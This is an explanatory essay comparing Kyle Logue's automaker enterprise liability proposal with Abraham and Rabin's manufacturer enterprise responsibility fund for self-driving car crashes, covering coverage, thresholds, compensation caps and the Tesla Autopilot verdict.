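# Kyle Logue's automaker liability proposal compared with Abraham and Rabin's manufacturer enterprise responsibility

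## Why do both proposals make the carmaker pay, and how do their reasons differ?

Enterprise liability makes a business pay for the injuries its activity or product causes, even if nobody proves carelessness or a defect. In 2019, American law professors published two plans to apply this rule to carmakers, who now pay for only a small share of the country's crash injuries.

In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2019), law professors Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia and Robert Rabin of Stanford proposed manufacturer enterprise responsibility, or MER. Makers of highly automated vehicles, which drive themselves without a human ready to take over, would pay into a national fund. The fund would compensate people for bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of those vehicles, and with few exceptions its payments would replace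 the right to sue. Congress would have to enact the scheme, which would start once such vehicles made up about a quarter of all registered vehicles. Abraham and Rabin liken the change to workers' compensation, the century-old system under which employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault.

Kyle Logue of the University of Michigan proposed a broader rule in *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents?* (2019), an article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*. His "comprehensive automaker enterprise liability" would replace negligence suits against drivers, defect suits against carmakers and state no-fault systems. Anyone who suffered physical injury or property damage in a crash could claim from the vehicle's manufacturer by showing only that the harm "arose out of the use of" the vehicle. The rule would cover every car sold after the law took effect, whether a person,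 a computer or both did the driving. Logue calls this a rough outline. His article does not discuss Abraham and Rabin's, although Ellen Bublick had reviewed a draft of theirs on the legal scholarship website Jotwell in July 2018. The comparison below uses this article, not Logue's longer 2019 article in the *Journal of Law and Mobility*, "The Deterrence Case for Comprehensive Automaker Enterprise Liability".

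### Who pays for a crash now

In most US states, a person injured in a crash recovers money by proving that a driver was negligent, meaning that the driver didn't act as a reasonable driver would have. The driver's liability insurer then pays, up to the policy limit. Abraham and Rabin point out that claimants almost never pursue the driver's own savings, so the main financial penalty for careless driving is a higher premium later. By their 2019 count, twelve states instead had no-fault systems, in which crash victims claim first from their own car insurance and may sue only when their losses pass a threshold. The state sets that threshold in dollars or by the seriousness of the injury.

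Carmakers are liable when a victim can show a product defect, which US law divides into manufacturing, design and warning defects. If a takeover alarm fails to sound as designed, that is a manufacturing defect, and the carmaker is liable however careful it was. Design defects are harder to prove because the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the crash, and the court weighs the cost of that design against the harm it would have prevented. Logue therefore treats most defect law as negligence law in effect. Defect law also covers few crashes. In federal figures that Abraham and Rabin cite, vehicle defects account for about two percent of crashes and driver error for more than ninety percent. Health and disability insurers, public programmes and the victims themselves bear the losses that these sources of compensation leave unpaid.

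Defect law can still produce large awards. On 1 August 2025, Tesla lost $243 million when a court found its Autopilot driver-assistance system defective in a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The Changing Lanes newsletter essay *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* begins with this case. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, had argued that carmakers were wrong to think the supervising driver would always take all the blame. Carmakers advertise automation to win drivers' trust, and when a driver who trusted the system cannot take back control in time, the maker is likely to bear the main liability.

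Enterprise liability does not require fault or a defect, but it still requires a causal link between the car and the injury. Abraham and Rabin would not compensate a cyclist who rode into the back of an automated car that was stopping properly, because the injury would not arise out of the car's operation. They expect such cases to be rare. Bublick, in her Jotwell review, was less sure, because rain, snow, road design and the behaviour of nearby vehicles all contribute to crashes, and someone must still decide when to attribute the injury to the car.

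Whether a car counts as automated depends on its level on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0 the human does everything. At Levels 1 and 2 the system handles parts of the driving while the human watches the road. At Level 3 the system also watches the road in some circumstances, but the human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle never needs a human to take over, but it works only in certain places and conditions. A Level 5 vehicle can go wherever a human could drive. Abraham and Rabin call vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 highly automated and any vehicle below Level 4 a "conventional vehicle", even one that steers itself down a motorway while its driver supervises.

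### The reasoning they share

A liability rule can change how carefully people make or drive cars, which legal economists call the care level. It can also change how many cars people buy and how much they drive, which economists call the activity level.

The first reason for making the carmaker pay concerns care in manufacture. If an automatic brake adds $200 to the cost of each car and prevents an average of $300 of injuries over the car's life, a maker that pays for all injuries will fit it, because this saves $100 per car. It will leave out a $400 brake that prevents no more injuries. Under a negligence rule, the maker will reach the same decisions only if it expects judges and juries to weigh costs and benefits correctly. Logue doubts that they can. He thinks makers may overspend on features that would impress a jury, or underspend because courts accept outdated industry custom as adequate.

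Full responsibility also gives a carmaker a reason to look for ways to prevent crashes that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Abraham and Rabin give the example of vehicle-to-vehicle communication, in which cars signal each other to avoid collisions. If one car's system works and the other's fails, the maker of the working system would not be liable under a fault rule. Abraham and Rabin would still have that maker pay for injuries to its own car's occupants. The maker then has a reason to develop a car that can handle the failure of another car's system, and nobody has to litigate whose system failed.

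Both proposals also make the carmaker pay so that the price of a car includes the cost of its crashes. A car with no defects, driven carefully, will still crash now and then. A maker that was not negligent owes nothing for those crashes, so the purchase price leaves them out, and Logue reasons that people therefore buy more cars than they would if they faced the full cost. A maker that must pay for every crash adds the expected cost (the probability of an injury times what it costs) to the price. Abraham and Rabin likewise argue that including crash costs in the price of automated vehicles will prevent an "excessive" number of them from being on the road.

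This mechanism works differently in the two plans because they cover different cars. Under Logue's, every new car carries the surcharge and the safest carry the smallest, so driverless cars gain a price advantage if they crash less. Under MER, only automated vehicles carry it, so their prices would include the cost of crashes while the prices of conventional cars would not. Owners of conventional cars must pay for liability insurance, which closes part of the gap. The rest would still push buyers away from a technology that its supporters expect to cut crashes by 80 to 90 percent. Bublick noted that the 2018 draft suggested government subsidies as an answer. In the published article, Abraham and Rabin argue that the profits at stake are too large for MER to discourage development much, and that its costs would be steadier than those of lawsuits. That is a fair reply to concerns about research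 spending, but it does less to address the effect of higher prices on buyers.

The last reason the proposals share is that courts would struggle to judge whether a product's design is defective. Suppose a car's sensors fail to detect a cyclist against the sky and sun, and the car injures her. Under defect law, she must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have detected her. Abraham and Rabin think this test will become unworkable for highly automated vehicles, because their software learns from road data, changes continually, and may be a trade secret. Logue had long held a more general version of this view. Hanson and Logue (1990), in *The First-Party Insurance Externality*, argued that to find the right design for almost any product, a court would have to estimate the production cost and accident cost of every alternative, and how many people would buy each one at each price.

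The Tesla verdict is some evidence that juries can decide these cases, though it came six years after the crash and concerned a system that a human was supposed to supervise. Abraham and Rabin concede that recorded vehicle data may make the causes of some crashes easier to find. They also consider a simpler defect test, which Mark Geistfeld of New York University proposed in 2017. Under his test, while automated cars are still new, makers would escape design liability if premarket testing showed their vehicles to be at least twice as safe as conventional ones and they warned buyers of the remaining risk. Abraham and Rabin reply that every maker will easily pass this test if the safety forecasts are anywhere near right. They add that a chainsaw guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard.

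Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises an objection that applies to both plans. Most people already have insurance against injury, and Geistfeld argues that strict enterprise liability would make them pay again for much of the same cover through the price of the product. Unless the gain in safety exceeds the extra cost, the rule harms the people it is meant to protect. Hanson and Logue addressed a form of this objection in 1990. If health insurers can recover what they paid from the manufacturer (a right called subrogation), health premiums should fall as product prices rise, and nobody pays twice. Whether premiums would fall by as much as prices rise is an empirical question, and the answer could decide whether either plan is worth its cost.

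### Where the reasoning parts

Abraham and Rabin would make the carmaker pay mainly because the people inside a highly automated vehicle do not control it. Those people decide only whether to buy it or ride in it, while the carmaker designs the driving system or chooses its supplier.

They compare this with having owners insure themselves. Owner insurance gives drivers of conventional cars some reason to be careful, because insurers can charge more after a crash. The owner of an automated car has no driving to improve, so premiums could make the car safer only by influencing its maker. Buyers would have to compare insurance quotes for each model and let the differences affect their choice. The maker would then have to work out how many of its lost sales were due to high premiums and redesign the car accordingly. Charging the maker directly gives it the same incentive without these intermediate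 steps.

This argument doesn't apply to a car with a person at the wheel, and Abraham and Rabin would leave driver liability in place there. But they write that because insurance absorbs the loss, the threat of liability gives drivers only "very attenuated safety incentives". In a footnote they ask why makers can sell cars capable of 120 miles an hour without facing liability when some drivers predictably go nearly that fast and crash. They also list devices that would make ordinary driving safer, such as alcohol interlocks and drowsiness detectors, and doubt that the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, will make the best use of them. A reader could easily take these points as a case for making the manufacturers of conventional cars pay too.

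Logue argues that negligence law would make people drive well only if drivers knew the risks, knew the law, weighed both rationally and bore the cost of their mistakes, and if courts applied the standard accurately. He thinks these conditions are almost certainly not met. Few drivers know how much texting raises the chance of a crash, and most probably underestimate it. They have at best a vague idea of when a court would hold them liable, and because they have insurance, they don't bear the full cost of their mistakes.

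The insurance point goes back to the 1990 article. First-party insurance, such as health or disability cover, pays for the policyholder's own losses. Hanson and Logue observed that these insurers rarely adjust premiums for which products a person buys, how many, or how carefully the person uses them. Owning a slippery bathtub, for example, doesn't raise anyone's health premium. Even smokers, at that time, almost never paid extra under the group plans and public programmes that supplied most health cover. A person who makes a risky choice therefore pays almost none of the resulting expense, which is spread over everyone in the pool. Hanson and Logue call this the first-party insurance externality. It is a form of moral hazard, which they compare to a dinner where the guests have agreed to split the bill.

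Their example is a pair of lawnmowers that differ only in safety. With some invented figures it runs like this.

| | Safer mower | Riskier mower |
|---|---|---|
| Price when the maker is not liable | $320 | $290 |
| Expected injury cost | $20 | $80 |
| Full cost to society | $340 | $370 |
| Price under enterprise liability | $340 | $370 |

The safer mower costs less once injuries are counted. But a buyer whose health premium is the same either way compares only the shelf prices, $320 and $290, and takes the riskier one. Makers therefore have no reason to spend $30 on safety that customers will not pay for. If makers must cover the injuries, the shelf price equals the full cost, so the safer mower is cheaper and buyers choose it.

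Insurers could in principle correct this themselves by charging owners of the riskier mower more. Hanson and Logue explain that they don't because studying every product is expensive and the insurer that pays for the research wouldn't keep its advantage over rivals. As soon as it raised premiums for the riskier mower, the manufacturer would have an incentive to fix it.

Cars were a hard case for this theory because car insurers do sort customers by age, driving record and type of car, using information that comes largely from the police. Hanson and Logue allowed that car insurance might be the exception. Logue's 2019 article therefore also relies on the claim that car insurance pays for only part of the damage. In most states the compulsory minimum cover is far below the cost of a single serious injury. Much of the rest is paid by health and disability insurers, who do not ask how their customers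 drive, or by taxpayers. Logue says that the car insurers' share is small in many cases, but he gives no figure. His case for extending the theory to ordinary cars depends on that share being small, and he grants that only empirical research could show whether his plan would deter crashes.

If Logue is right, his argument applies to a family car with a human driver as much as to a robotaxi, because a health insurer's premium does not depend on who was steering. Abraham and Rabin's argument applies only to the robotaxi. Bublick noticed the tension in a draft of Logue's article. She wrote that the proposed legal regime looked much like older proposals for enterprise liability in general, and that automation seemed to have little influence on it. In a later paper, *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026), Logue defends enterprise liability wherever the business is best placed to reduce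 a physical risk, consumers do not respond to the cost, and the remaining risk is insurable. Autonomous vehicles are one of his examples, but he says the test is not specific to AI.

In 1990 Hanson and Logue conceded that enterprise liability improves what manufacturers do and how much people buy, but cannot by itself get consumers to take proper care, because insurance still pays for their injuries. This limit hardly matters for driverless cars, but Logue's proposal also covers ordinary cars, where the driver's care is most of the problem. It would abolish the negligence suits that now give drivers whatever weak incentive they have to be careful. Logue expects carmakers to restore that incentive by passing much of the risk to car insurers, who can charge people according to how they drive.

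## Which vehicles would each proposal cover, and when?

Logue's rule would apply to new cars as soon as the law took effect. Abraham and Rabin's fund would not open until highly automated vehicles made up about a quarter of all registered vehicles. At the end of 2026, they make up less than 0.01%.

### Why the fund would start at Level 4

Abraham and Rabin leave out Level 3 cars, whose drivers must be ready to take over. Some crashes in these cars would come from the automated system, some from a driver who took over badly, and some from both. If the fund paid only for crashes that arose from the automated driving, it would have to work out the cause of each crash before paying, which Abraham and Rabin call "a game not worth the candle".

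Abraham and Rabin would leave these crashes to the courts, which they expect to cope for a while. Suppose a Level 3 car's software fails to predict that the driver will need to take over on a narrow mountain road. A court can ask whether the designers should have foreseen it, much as it would ask about a blind-spot alert that missed a car. The case is harder if a child dashes into the road, because nobody could have taken over in time. At some point it becomes unreasonable to expect engineers to have designed for the hazard, and Abraham and Rabin ask what criteria a court would use to locate that point.

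The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is blurred. SAE, which wrote the scale, accepts that one vehicle may operate at different levels depending on which features are switched on. A car might drive itself on the motorway but need a watchful human in town. Abraham and Rabin suggest that the law could name certain core features that must be highly automated, but in 2019 they thought it too early to list them. They imagined people driving a Level 4 car manually only for a few feet, for example to get it onto a repair lift. If people instead buy cars that they drive themselves for half of each trip, the fund would again have to find out whether the person or the car was driving.

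Abraham and Rabin considered letting carmakers certify their own vehicles for coverage, perhaps for the first five to ten years, but decided against it for now. They worry that a maker facing many lawsuits over a dangerous design might opt its next models into the fund to save on legal costs instead of fixing the design. This would save money only if the fund cost the maker less than lawsuits would. It might, because the fund would cap most kinds of payment and would at first charge makers by market share, so makers of safer cars would bear part of the cost.

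### The 25 percent threshold

Until the fund opened, negligence and defect law would apply to every vehicle, including driverless ones. Abraham and Rabin think it would be unfair, and politically unwise, to put a new technology under a very different liability system while most crashes still involved ordinary cars. They also expect early crashes to raise problems nobody can foresee.

Abraham and Rabin call the 25 percent figure a "placeholder" that is neither arbitrary nor "set in stone". They care mainly that the share be substantial, and the best figure may depend on things like whether buyers mostly choose Level 4 or Level 5 vehicles.

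The wait fits awkwardly with their main argument. A robotaxi passenger already has no control over the car, and a jury will find its software as hard to judge when there are 4,000 such cars as when there are 70 million. The reasons for waiting are politics and the difficulty of running two systems side by side. Those reasons would be less persuasive to someone who thought current law was already failing people injured by driverless cars.

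Reaching the threshold would take a long time. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 4,488 vehicles in its whole fleet on 30 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. If the country has roughly 280 million registered vehicles, the threshold is 70 million, more than 15,000 times the size of Waymo's fleet. Including Tesla would change little, because its driverless service is much smaller than Waymo's, and Electrek (2026) reported in May that most of its rides still had a safety driver on board.

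A June recall covered just over 3,800 Waymo cars (Dent 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). If that was the whole fleet, it had grown by about 18 percent in five and a half months. If growth continued to compound at that rate, Waymo alone would reach 70 million vehicles in the early 2050s. Two recall counts are weak evidence for a forecast, but the date is fairly close to the more cautious of the predictions Abraham and Rabin cite. Bansal and Kockelman forecast in 2017 that 24.8 percent of vehicles would be highly automated by 2045 on conservative assumptions, and 87.2 percent on optimistic ones.

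A count of registered vehicles also understates how much driverless cars are used, because a robotaxi can be on the road most of the day while a family car sits parked. Waymo's cars are also limited to certain cities. Abraham and Rabin recognise that automation will spread faster in some states than in others, but their trigger is national. Until it is met, crash victims in Phoenix would have to prove negligence or a defect even if most cars in the city were robotaxis.

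### A crash that only Logue's rule would reach

The scope of the two plans matters most now for partial automation, as the $243 million Tesla verdict shows. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died and he was severely injured.

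In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal crash. As Michigan Public (2025) reported, Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages came to $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits its total to $172 million, which the plaintiffs dispute. The judge upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

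Tesla then appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A coalition of business groups filed a brief the same day opposing any duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not standard. The coalition's page on the case, U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

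Autopilot needs a driver to supervise it, so Abraham and Rabin would class the Model S as a conventional vehicle. Even if the fund had been operating, Angulo and the Benavides family would have had to sue, as they did. If Logue's rule had been in force when Tesla sold the car, they would have needed to show only that their injuries arose out of its use. Tesla would have owed all of the losses that the rule covers, and nobody would have had to divide the blame between McGee and the software. Robertson had expected carmakers to bear the main liability in cases like this, but the jury assigned Tesla the smaller share of the compensatory damages, though it awarded punitive damages against Tesla alone.

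The plaintiffs would also have had much less to prove. Electrek reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025, after the company denied having certain crash data and an outside researcher retrieved them. A claimant under Logue's rule wouldn't need such data to show a defect. But Logue would probably allow compensation only for economic losses, so the family and Angulo might have received far less than the jury awarded.

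### Crashes between conventional and automated vehicles

In its early years, the fund's typical case would be what Abraham and Rabin call a mixed accident, a crash between a conventional vehicle and a highly automated one. Suppose that a quarter of vehicles are automated, that they crash as often as the others, and that cars run into each other at random. Both cars would be automated in about 6 percent of two-car crashes (0.25 × 0.25), and exactly one would be in about 38 percent (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). Mixed accidents would be six times as common as crashes between two automated cars, and would stay more common until two thirds of vehicles were automated. If automated cars crash less often, the imbalance would be greater.

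Abraham and Rabin discuss three ways to treat people hurt in the conventional car. One is to let them sue as they can now. This takes away no rights, but the owner of the automated car will rarely have been negligent, so most claimants would have to prove that the car was defective. When the alleged defect was in the driving system, courts would face the disputes over software design that the fund is meant to avoid.

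Another option is to let people in conventional cars claim from the fund in exchange for giving up the right to sue. The makers of automated vehicles would then have a reason to develop cars that can avoid badly driven conventional ones. Abraham and Rabin consider three objections. The first is that people in conventional cars would have paid nothing towards the fund. Abraham and Rabin reply that the same is true of pedestrians, whom the fund would pay anyway, and that in no-fault states a car owner's insurance already covers passengers and pedestrians who paid nothing for it. The second objection is that these claimants never chose to buy or ride in an automated car, so it seems wrong to take away their right to sue. Abraham and Rabin think payment regardless of fault is a generous exchange, and that the right to sue will be worth less as automated cars improve.

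Abraham and Rabin find it harder to justify compensating drivers who cause the crash themselves. Under their proposal, a drunk driver who hit an automated car could claim from its manufacturer. Ideally the car would have avoided him, but no car can avoid every drunk driver, and they grant that this objection has considerable weight. As a compromise, they would exclude injuries from egregious negligence when the automated car played almost no part in the crash, such as when a driver runs into the back of one that has nearly stopped.

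The remaining option is to make owners of conventional cars buy insurance for their own injuries in mixed accidents, with the same benefits as the fund. Owners would then pay for their own protection, but the makers of automated cars would not pay for some injuries that their technology helped cause, and would lose the incentive to prevent them. Some owners also wouldn't buy the insurance. Abraham and Rabin cite 2015 figures in which 13 percent of drivers nationally, and almost 27 percent in at least one state, lacked the liability insurance that their state required.

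Abraham and Rabin don't say which option they would choose. They answer most of the objections to opening the fund, which suggests that they lean that way. Yet they write in their conclusion that it makes sense to begin with existing tort law for mixed accidents, and that its deficiencies will become apparent over time. They may mean only the years before the fund opens. On the assumptions above, keeping lawsuits would at first limit the fund to the occupants of 25 percent of the cars in two-car crashes, while opening it would raise that share to about 44 percent.

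Abraham and Rabin are clearer about people hurt inside the automated car. Its occupants would claim from the fund, and they would prefer to abolish occupants' right to sue the human driver who hit them. If that proved unwise or politically impossible, the driver would remain liable only for losses that the fund had not paid. Abraham and Rabin want to move victims into one system as fast as possible, but their preferred version has a drawback they don't discuss. If a careless driver injured a robotaxi passenger, the robotaxi's maker would pay for the injury instead of the driver or the driver's insurer.

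Logue's proposal has no mixed accidents in this sense, because his rule applies regardless of who or what was driving. There would still be crashes between cars sold before the law and cars sold after it. Logue asks whether the older cars should stay exempt or come under the rule gradually, but he does not settle the question. If Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year, his rule would reach a quarter of the fleet in four or five years. Covering the whole fleet would take far longer, and until then the courts would need some of the law he wants to replace.

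### What the rules would do to car prices

The choice of vehicles also determines how each plan would affect the price of a driverless car relative to a human-driven one. As an invented example, a new human-driven car causes $12,000 of crash losses over its life and a driverless car causes $3,000. Of the $12,000, the owner's liability premiums cover $7,000, and health insurers and the public bear the other $5,000.

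| | Human-driven car | Driverless car | Driverless car's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash cost the buyer pays under Logue's rule | $12,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| Crash cost the buyer pays under an active MER | $7,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |

The $5,000 difference between the plans is the part of the human-driven car's losses that its owner's premiums don't cover. If premiums covered $11,000, the plans would differ by only $1,000. So the price advantage of Logue's plan depends on his claim that car insurance pays for only part of the damage.

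The example assumes that makers pass on the whole cost, that buyers treat a dollar of insurance premium like a dollar of purchase price, and that both cars travel the same distance. It also assumes that the plans compensate the same losses, which they don't, and that the driverless car's owner needs no liability insurance. Abraham and Rabin expect such owners to need a little, for risks like poor maintenance.

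A cost of $3,000 is 75 percent lower than one of $12,000, which is a conservative reduction compared with Waymo's latest crash record. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. In the five metropolitan areas it analysed, they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which suits this comparison because the maker would pay under both plans whether or not it was at fault.

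Opening the fund could make driverless cars less attractive. Under negligence and defect law, their makers pay only for injuries that someone can prove they are liable for. If those payments came to $1,000 a car (another invented figure), the driverless car's advantage would be $6,000 before the fund opened and $4,000 afterwards.

Abraham and Rabin offer a partial remedy. If the fund covered people in conventional cars, buyers of automated ones could receive a tax credit for part of the resulting price increase, and the government could phase out the credit as conventional cars disappeared. Suppose that these claims account for $1,000 of the driverless car's $3,000, and that the credit refunds $600. The advantage rises from $4,000 to $4,600. Even a full refund of the $1,000 would leave the advantage well short of $9,000, because the human-driven car's buyer would still not pay the $5,000.

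### The transition problems that Logue leaves open

Under Logue's proposal, the driverless car has a $9,000 advantage only over new human-driven cars. Its advantage over an exempt older car is $4,000, the same as under MER. In the example, a new human-driven car carries $12,000 of crash costs, while the owner of an exempt car with the same risks pays $7,000 in premiums and saves $5,000. Logue concedes at the end of his Cato Institute article that exempting older vehicles could create a large price gap between them and new ones. Some people would keep their old cars longer, and those cars would lack the newest safety features.

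Logue asks whether higher compulsory insurance could help with the transition. Requiring owners of exempt cars to buy enough insurance to pay for all the harm they cause would close the gap, but it would raise the cost of the cheapest cars.

Logue also leaves open whether a maker should stay responsible for a car throughout its useful life or for a fixed period, such as ten years. With lifetime responsibility, the maker would have to guess, when setting the price, what medical care will cost many years later and who will be driving the car by then. A ten-year limit makes the guess easier, but someone else must then pay for the crashes of older cars, and Logue doesn't say who. Abraham and Rabin have less of a problem because their cover would stay with the vehicle when it changed hands, and the vehicle's safety would depend little on its new owner.

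The change would affect poorer buyers most. Logue expects his plan to raise the cost of owning and driving a car, and notes that research has linked car ownership to upward mobility. He asks how low-income families would afford the higher cost but proposes no subsidy. MER would not raise their costs at first, because it adds nothing to the price of a conventional car. That would change if Congress required owners of conventional cars to insure themselves against mixed accidents. By the time a quarter of vehicles were automated, many of those owners would probably be unable to afford a newer car.

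## Who would be paid, how much, and by which carmaker?

Both plans pay only for harm connected to a car. MER covers injuries that arise out of a car's "operation", while Logue's rule covers harm that arises out of its "use", which is arguably broader. If a passenger in a parked robotaxi opens the door and knocks over a cyclist, the passenger is using the car, but it is less clear that the car is operating. Neither article discusses the difference.

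### Careless pedestrians and skipped updates

Abraham and Rabin would not pay a pedestrian who steps directly in front of an automated car, because they consider the pedestrian so largely responsible that the injury doesn't arise out of the car's operation. But in discussing drunk drivers, they later write that automated cars could, and perhaps should, be able to avoid pedestrians who run into the street. It is hard to see why the fund should treat someone who runs out differently from someone who steps out. Refusing to pay either would give carmakers less reason to work on crashes that nobody can yet prevent, which was one of the main arguments for charging them, but if the fund pays both, the exclusion covers very few pedestrians.

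Logue states no exception for careless victims. In 1990 Hanson and Logue argued for enterprise liability without a contributory negligence defence, so a manufacturer would have to pay even if the victim had been careless. They were writing about product users, but if Logue took the same view of bystanders, the carmaker would pay a careless pedestrian in full.

The plans also differ when an owner skips a software update and the car then injures someone. MER excludes injuries that result from the owner's negligence, including failure to install updates, tampering with the software and poor maintenance. It also excludes injuries from careless manual driving, in the few situations where a person can still drive the car. The fund would have to prove that the owner was negligent and that the negligence caused the injury. Abraham and Rabin don't think choosing a route should count against an owner.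 They are less sure about a setting that lets the owner trade safety for speed.

Read literally, the exclusion applies to anyone the car injures, including a pedestrian who knew nothing about the update. The pedestrian would have to sue the owner for negligence and might recover little if the owner had little insurance. Abraham and Rabin do say that passengers and bystanders could sue a ride-hailing or rental company that neglected its cars.

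Under Logue's rule, the maker would presumably pay even if the car's software was outdated, because the injury still arose out of the car's use. That would give the maker a reason to install updates automatically or to prevent an outdated car from starting a trip. Manufacturer enterprise responsibility (MER) weakens this incentive, even though the maker can probably keep cars updated more reliably than thousands of owners can.

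Bublick's doubt about when to attribute a crash to the car applies to both wordings. In her Jotwell review, she expects a car's surroundings to matter at least as much once driver error disappears, and perhaps more, because cars will depend on signals from the road and from each other. Thieves who steal metals from a smart road could cause a crash in a car that was working perfectly. Abraham and Rabin would let the victim sue an outsider, such as a hacker or a vandal who drops something from a bridge, but this doesn't help when the crash is caused by snow and nobody is to blame. One of Bublick's suggestions would avoid having to decide whether the car caused a crash. Cars could transmit records of their crashes and near misses, and makers could pay a fine for each design error, such as running a red light, whether or not anyone was hurt.

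### What the payments would cover

The fund would pay all of a victim's medical expenses except small copayments. Abraham and Rabin suggest $25 for a visit to a doctor and up to 10 percent of a hospital bill, with a low ceiling such as $1,000. They want some copayments because workers' compensation and auto no-fault have been poor at controlling medical costs. They keep them small because most crash injuries are minor, so even modest copayments would noticeably reduce what carmakers pay and weaken their incentive to prevent crashes.

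The fund would also replace up to $1 million of lost wages, adjusted for inflation and paid in instalments. A person earning $40,000 a year would reach that limit after 25 years, and a person earning $200,000 after five. Abraham and Rabin recognise that the cap could leave a young, well-paid victim with a large uncompensated loss, since few Americans have private disability insurance that would cover it. But a higher cap would raise the price of every car, so low earners would pay more towards benefits that mainly high earners could claim.

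For specified permanent or long-term injuries, the fund would pay up to $500,000 for noneconomic loss, meaning pain, suffering and similar harm. A schedule would set the amounts, as in workers' compensation, but the payments would be much higher. Someone who was in pain for two months and then recovered would probably receive nothing for that pain. After a death, the heirs would receive up to $1 million, depending on their ages and relationship to the person who died.

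Car buyers could pay the manufacturer for extra cover, up to perhaps $10 million, which would protect the car's occupants and anyone else it injured. People who didn't own an automated car could buy extra cover from the fund. Abraham and Rabin don't treat any of these figures as final, and say there is no precise science to setting caps.

MER does not pay for property damage. Abraham and Rabin expect people to rely on their existing car and home insurance, and would prefer to abolish suits against makers for this damage too. This would save a good deal of paperwork, but a maker would pay nothing when its car damages another without injuring anyone, as happens in most crashes.

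In his Cato Institute article, Logue says that compensation would "probably" cover only economic losses: medical expenses, lost income and damaged property. He mentions no caps and no separate payment for a death. His reasons for leaving out noneconomic loss are that people rarely buy insurance against pain and suffering, which suggests that they don't want to pay for it, and that systems that replace lawsuits often exclude it as a political compromise. By 2026 he had moved to a schedule of payments that includes noneconomic loss.

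### A cyclist hit by a driverless car

Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist, who has $300,000 in medical bills, loses $1.4 million in wages over the following years and never fully recovers. The crash also destroys a $5,000 bicycle.

| Loss | MER | Logue's 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Medical bills, $300,000 | $300,000, less small copayments | $300,000 |
| Lost wages, $1.4 million | $1 million | $1.4 million |
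| Permanent injury | Up to $500,000 | Nothing |
| Bicycle, $5,000 | Nothing | $5,000 |
| Total | Up to about $1.8 million | $1.705 million |

MER pays this cyclist more only if the schedule values the injury at a little over $400,000, close to its maximum. If the car's buyer had paid for extra coverage, MER could replace all the wages and pay up to about $2.2 million, so the cyclist's compensation would depend on the buyer's choice.

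People who earn less could receive more from MER than under Logue's rule. With the same medical bills and injury but only $400,000 in lost wages, the cyclist would receive up to $1.2 million from MER and $705,000 under Logue's rule. A retired cyclist with no wages to lose would receive up to $800,000 from MER and $305,000 under Logue's rule. If the crash killed a child, the family could receive up to $1 million from MER but might receive little beyond the medical bills under Logue's rule.

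### Leaving out pain and suffering

The gap in Logue's rule also affects safety. He cites estimates that the noneconomic harm from car crashes is more than twice the economic harm, so a carmaker that pays only for economic losses pays less than a third of the total. Yet he argues that enterprise liability would make car prices reflect the "full expected costs" of crashes.

In the earlier example, a $200 automatic brake prevents $300 of injuries. If only $100 of that $300 is economic loss, a carmaker under Logue's rule would spend $200 on the brake to save $100 in liability. It would therefore leave the brake out, even though the brake is worth more than it costs.

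Logue's argument about insurance is somewhat persuasive. Insurance moves money to a time when the buyer will need it more. An injured person needs money for surgery and rent, but pain does not always make an extra dollar more useful. If carmakers had to compensate people for pain, car buyers would be paying for insurance that they could rarely be persuaded to buy separately. Geistfeld's objection that enterprise liability makes people pay twice for coverage they already have applies mainly to medical and wage payments, which Logue's proposal keeps.

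How much insurance people want doesn't show how much safety they want. Someone who would never insure against chronic pain might still pay a lot to avoid it. In 1990, Hanson and Logue described this as a trade-off between insurance and deterrence. They called the insurance effects of noneconomic damages ambiguous and the deterrence benefits unambiguous, since manufacturers that pay for all the harm will take the right amount of care. Logue's 2019 argument covers only insurance.

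Car buyers could supply part of the missing incentive. No insurer pays for their pain, so they have a reason to choose a car that is less likely to injure them. But they can do that only if they know the risks, and Logue thinks most drivers underestimate them. Buyers also have little selfish reason to pay for brakes that protect pedestrians, so the incentive to protect people outside the car is the weakest. MER has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it pays nothing for temporary pain and limits what it pays for permanent injuries.

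### When two makers' cars collide

If two automated cars from different makers collide, Abraham and Rabin would have each maker pay for the people in its own car. An injured pedestrian could choose which of the two cars to claim against, and that car's maker could not recover a share from the other maker. Abraham and Rabin expect the choices to be random, so that no maker pays more than its share over time. The optional extra cover could upset this, because a badly injured pedestrian would have good reason to choose the car with more cover, and makers that sold a lot of it would face more of these claims.

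Logue doesn't say how his rule would apply when cars from two different makers collide. Every victim's losses arise out of the use of both cars, so both makers are responsible. Each maker might pay for the people in its own car, as under MER, or for the people in the other car. Or victims might collect in full from either maker, and the makers would need a rule for dividing the bill. If that rule depended on which car had performed worse, it would bring back the arguments about fault that Logue wants to end.

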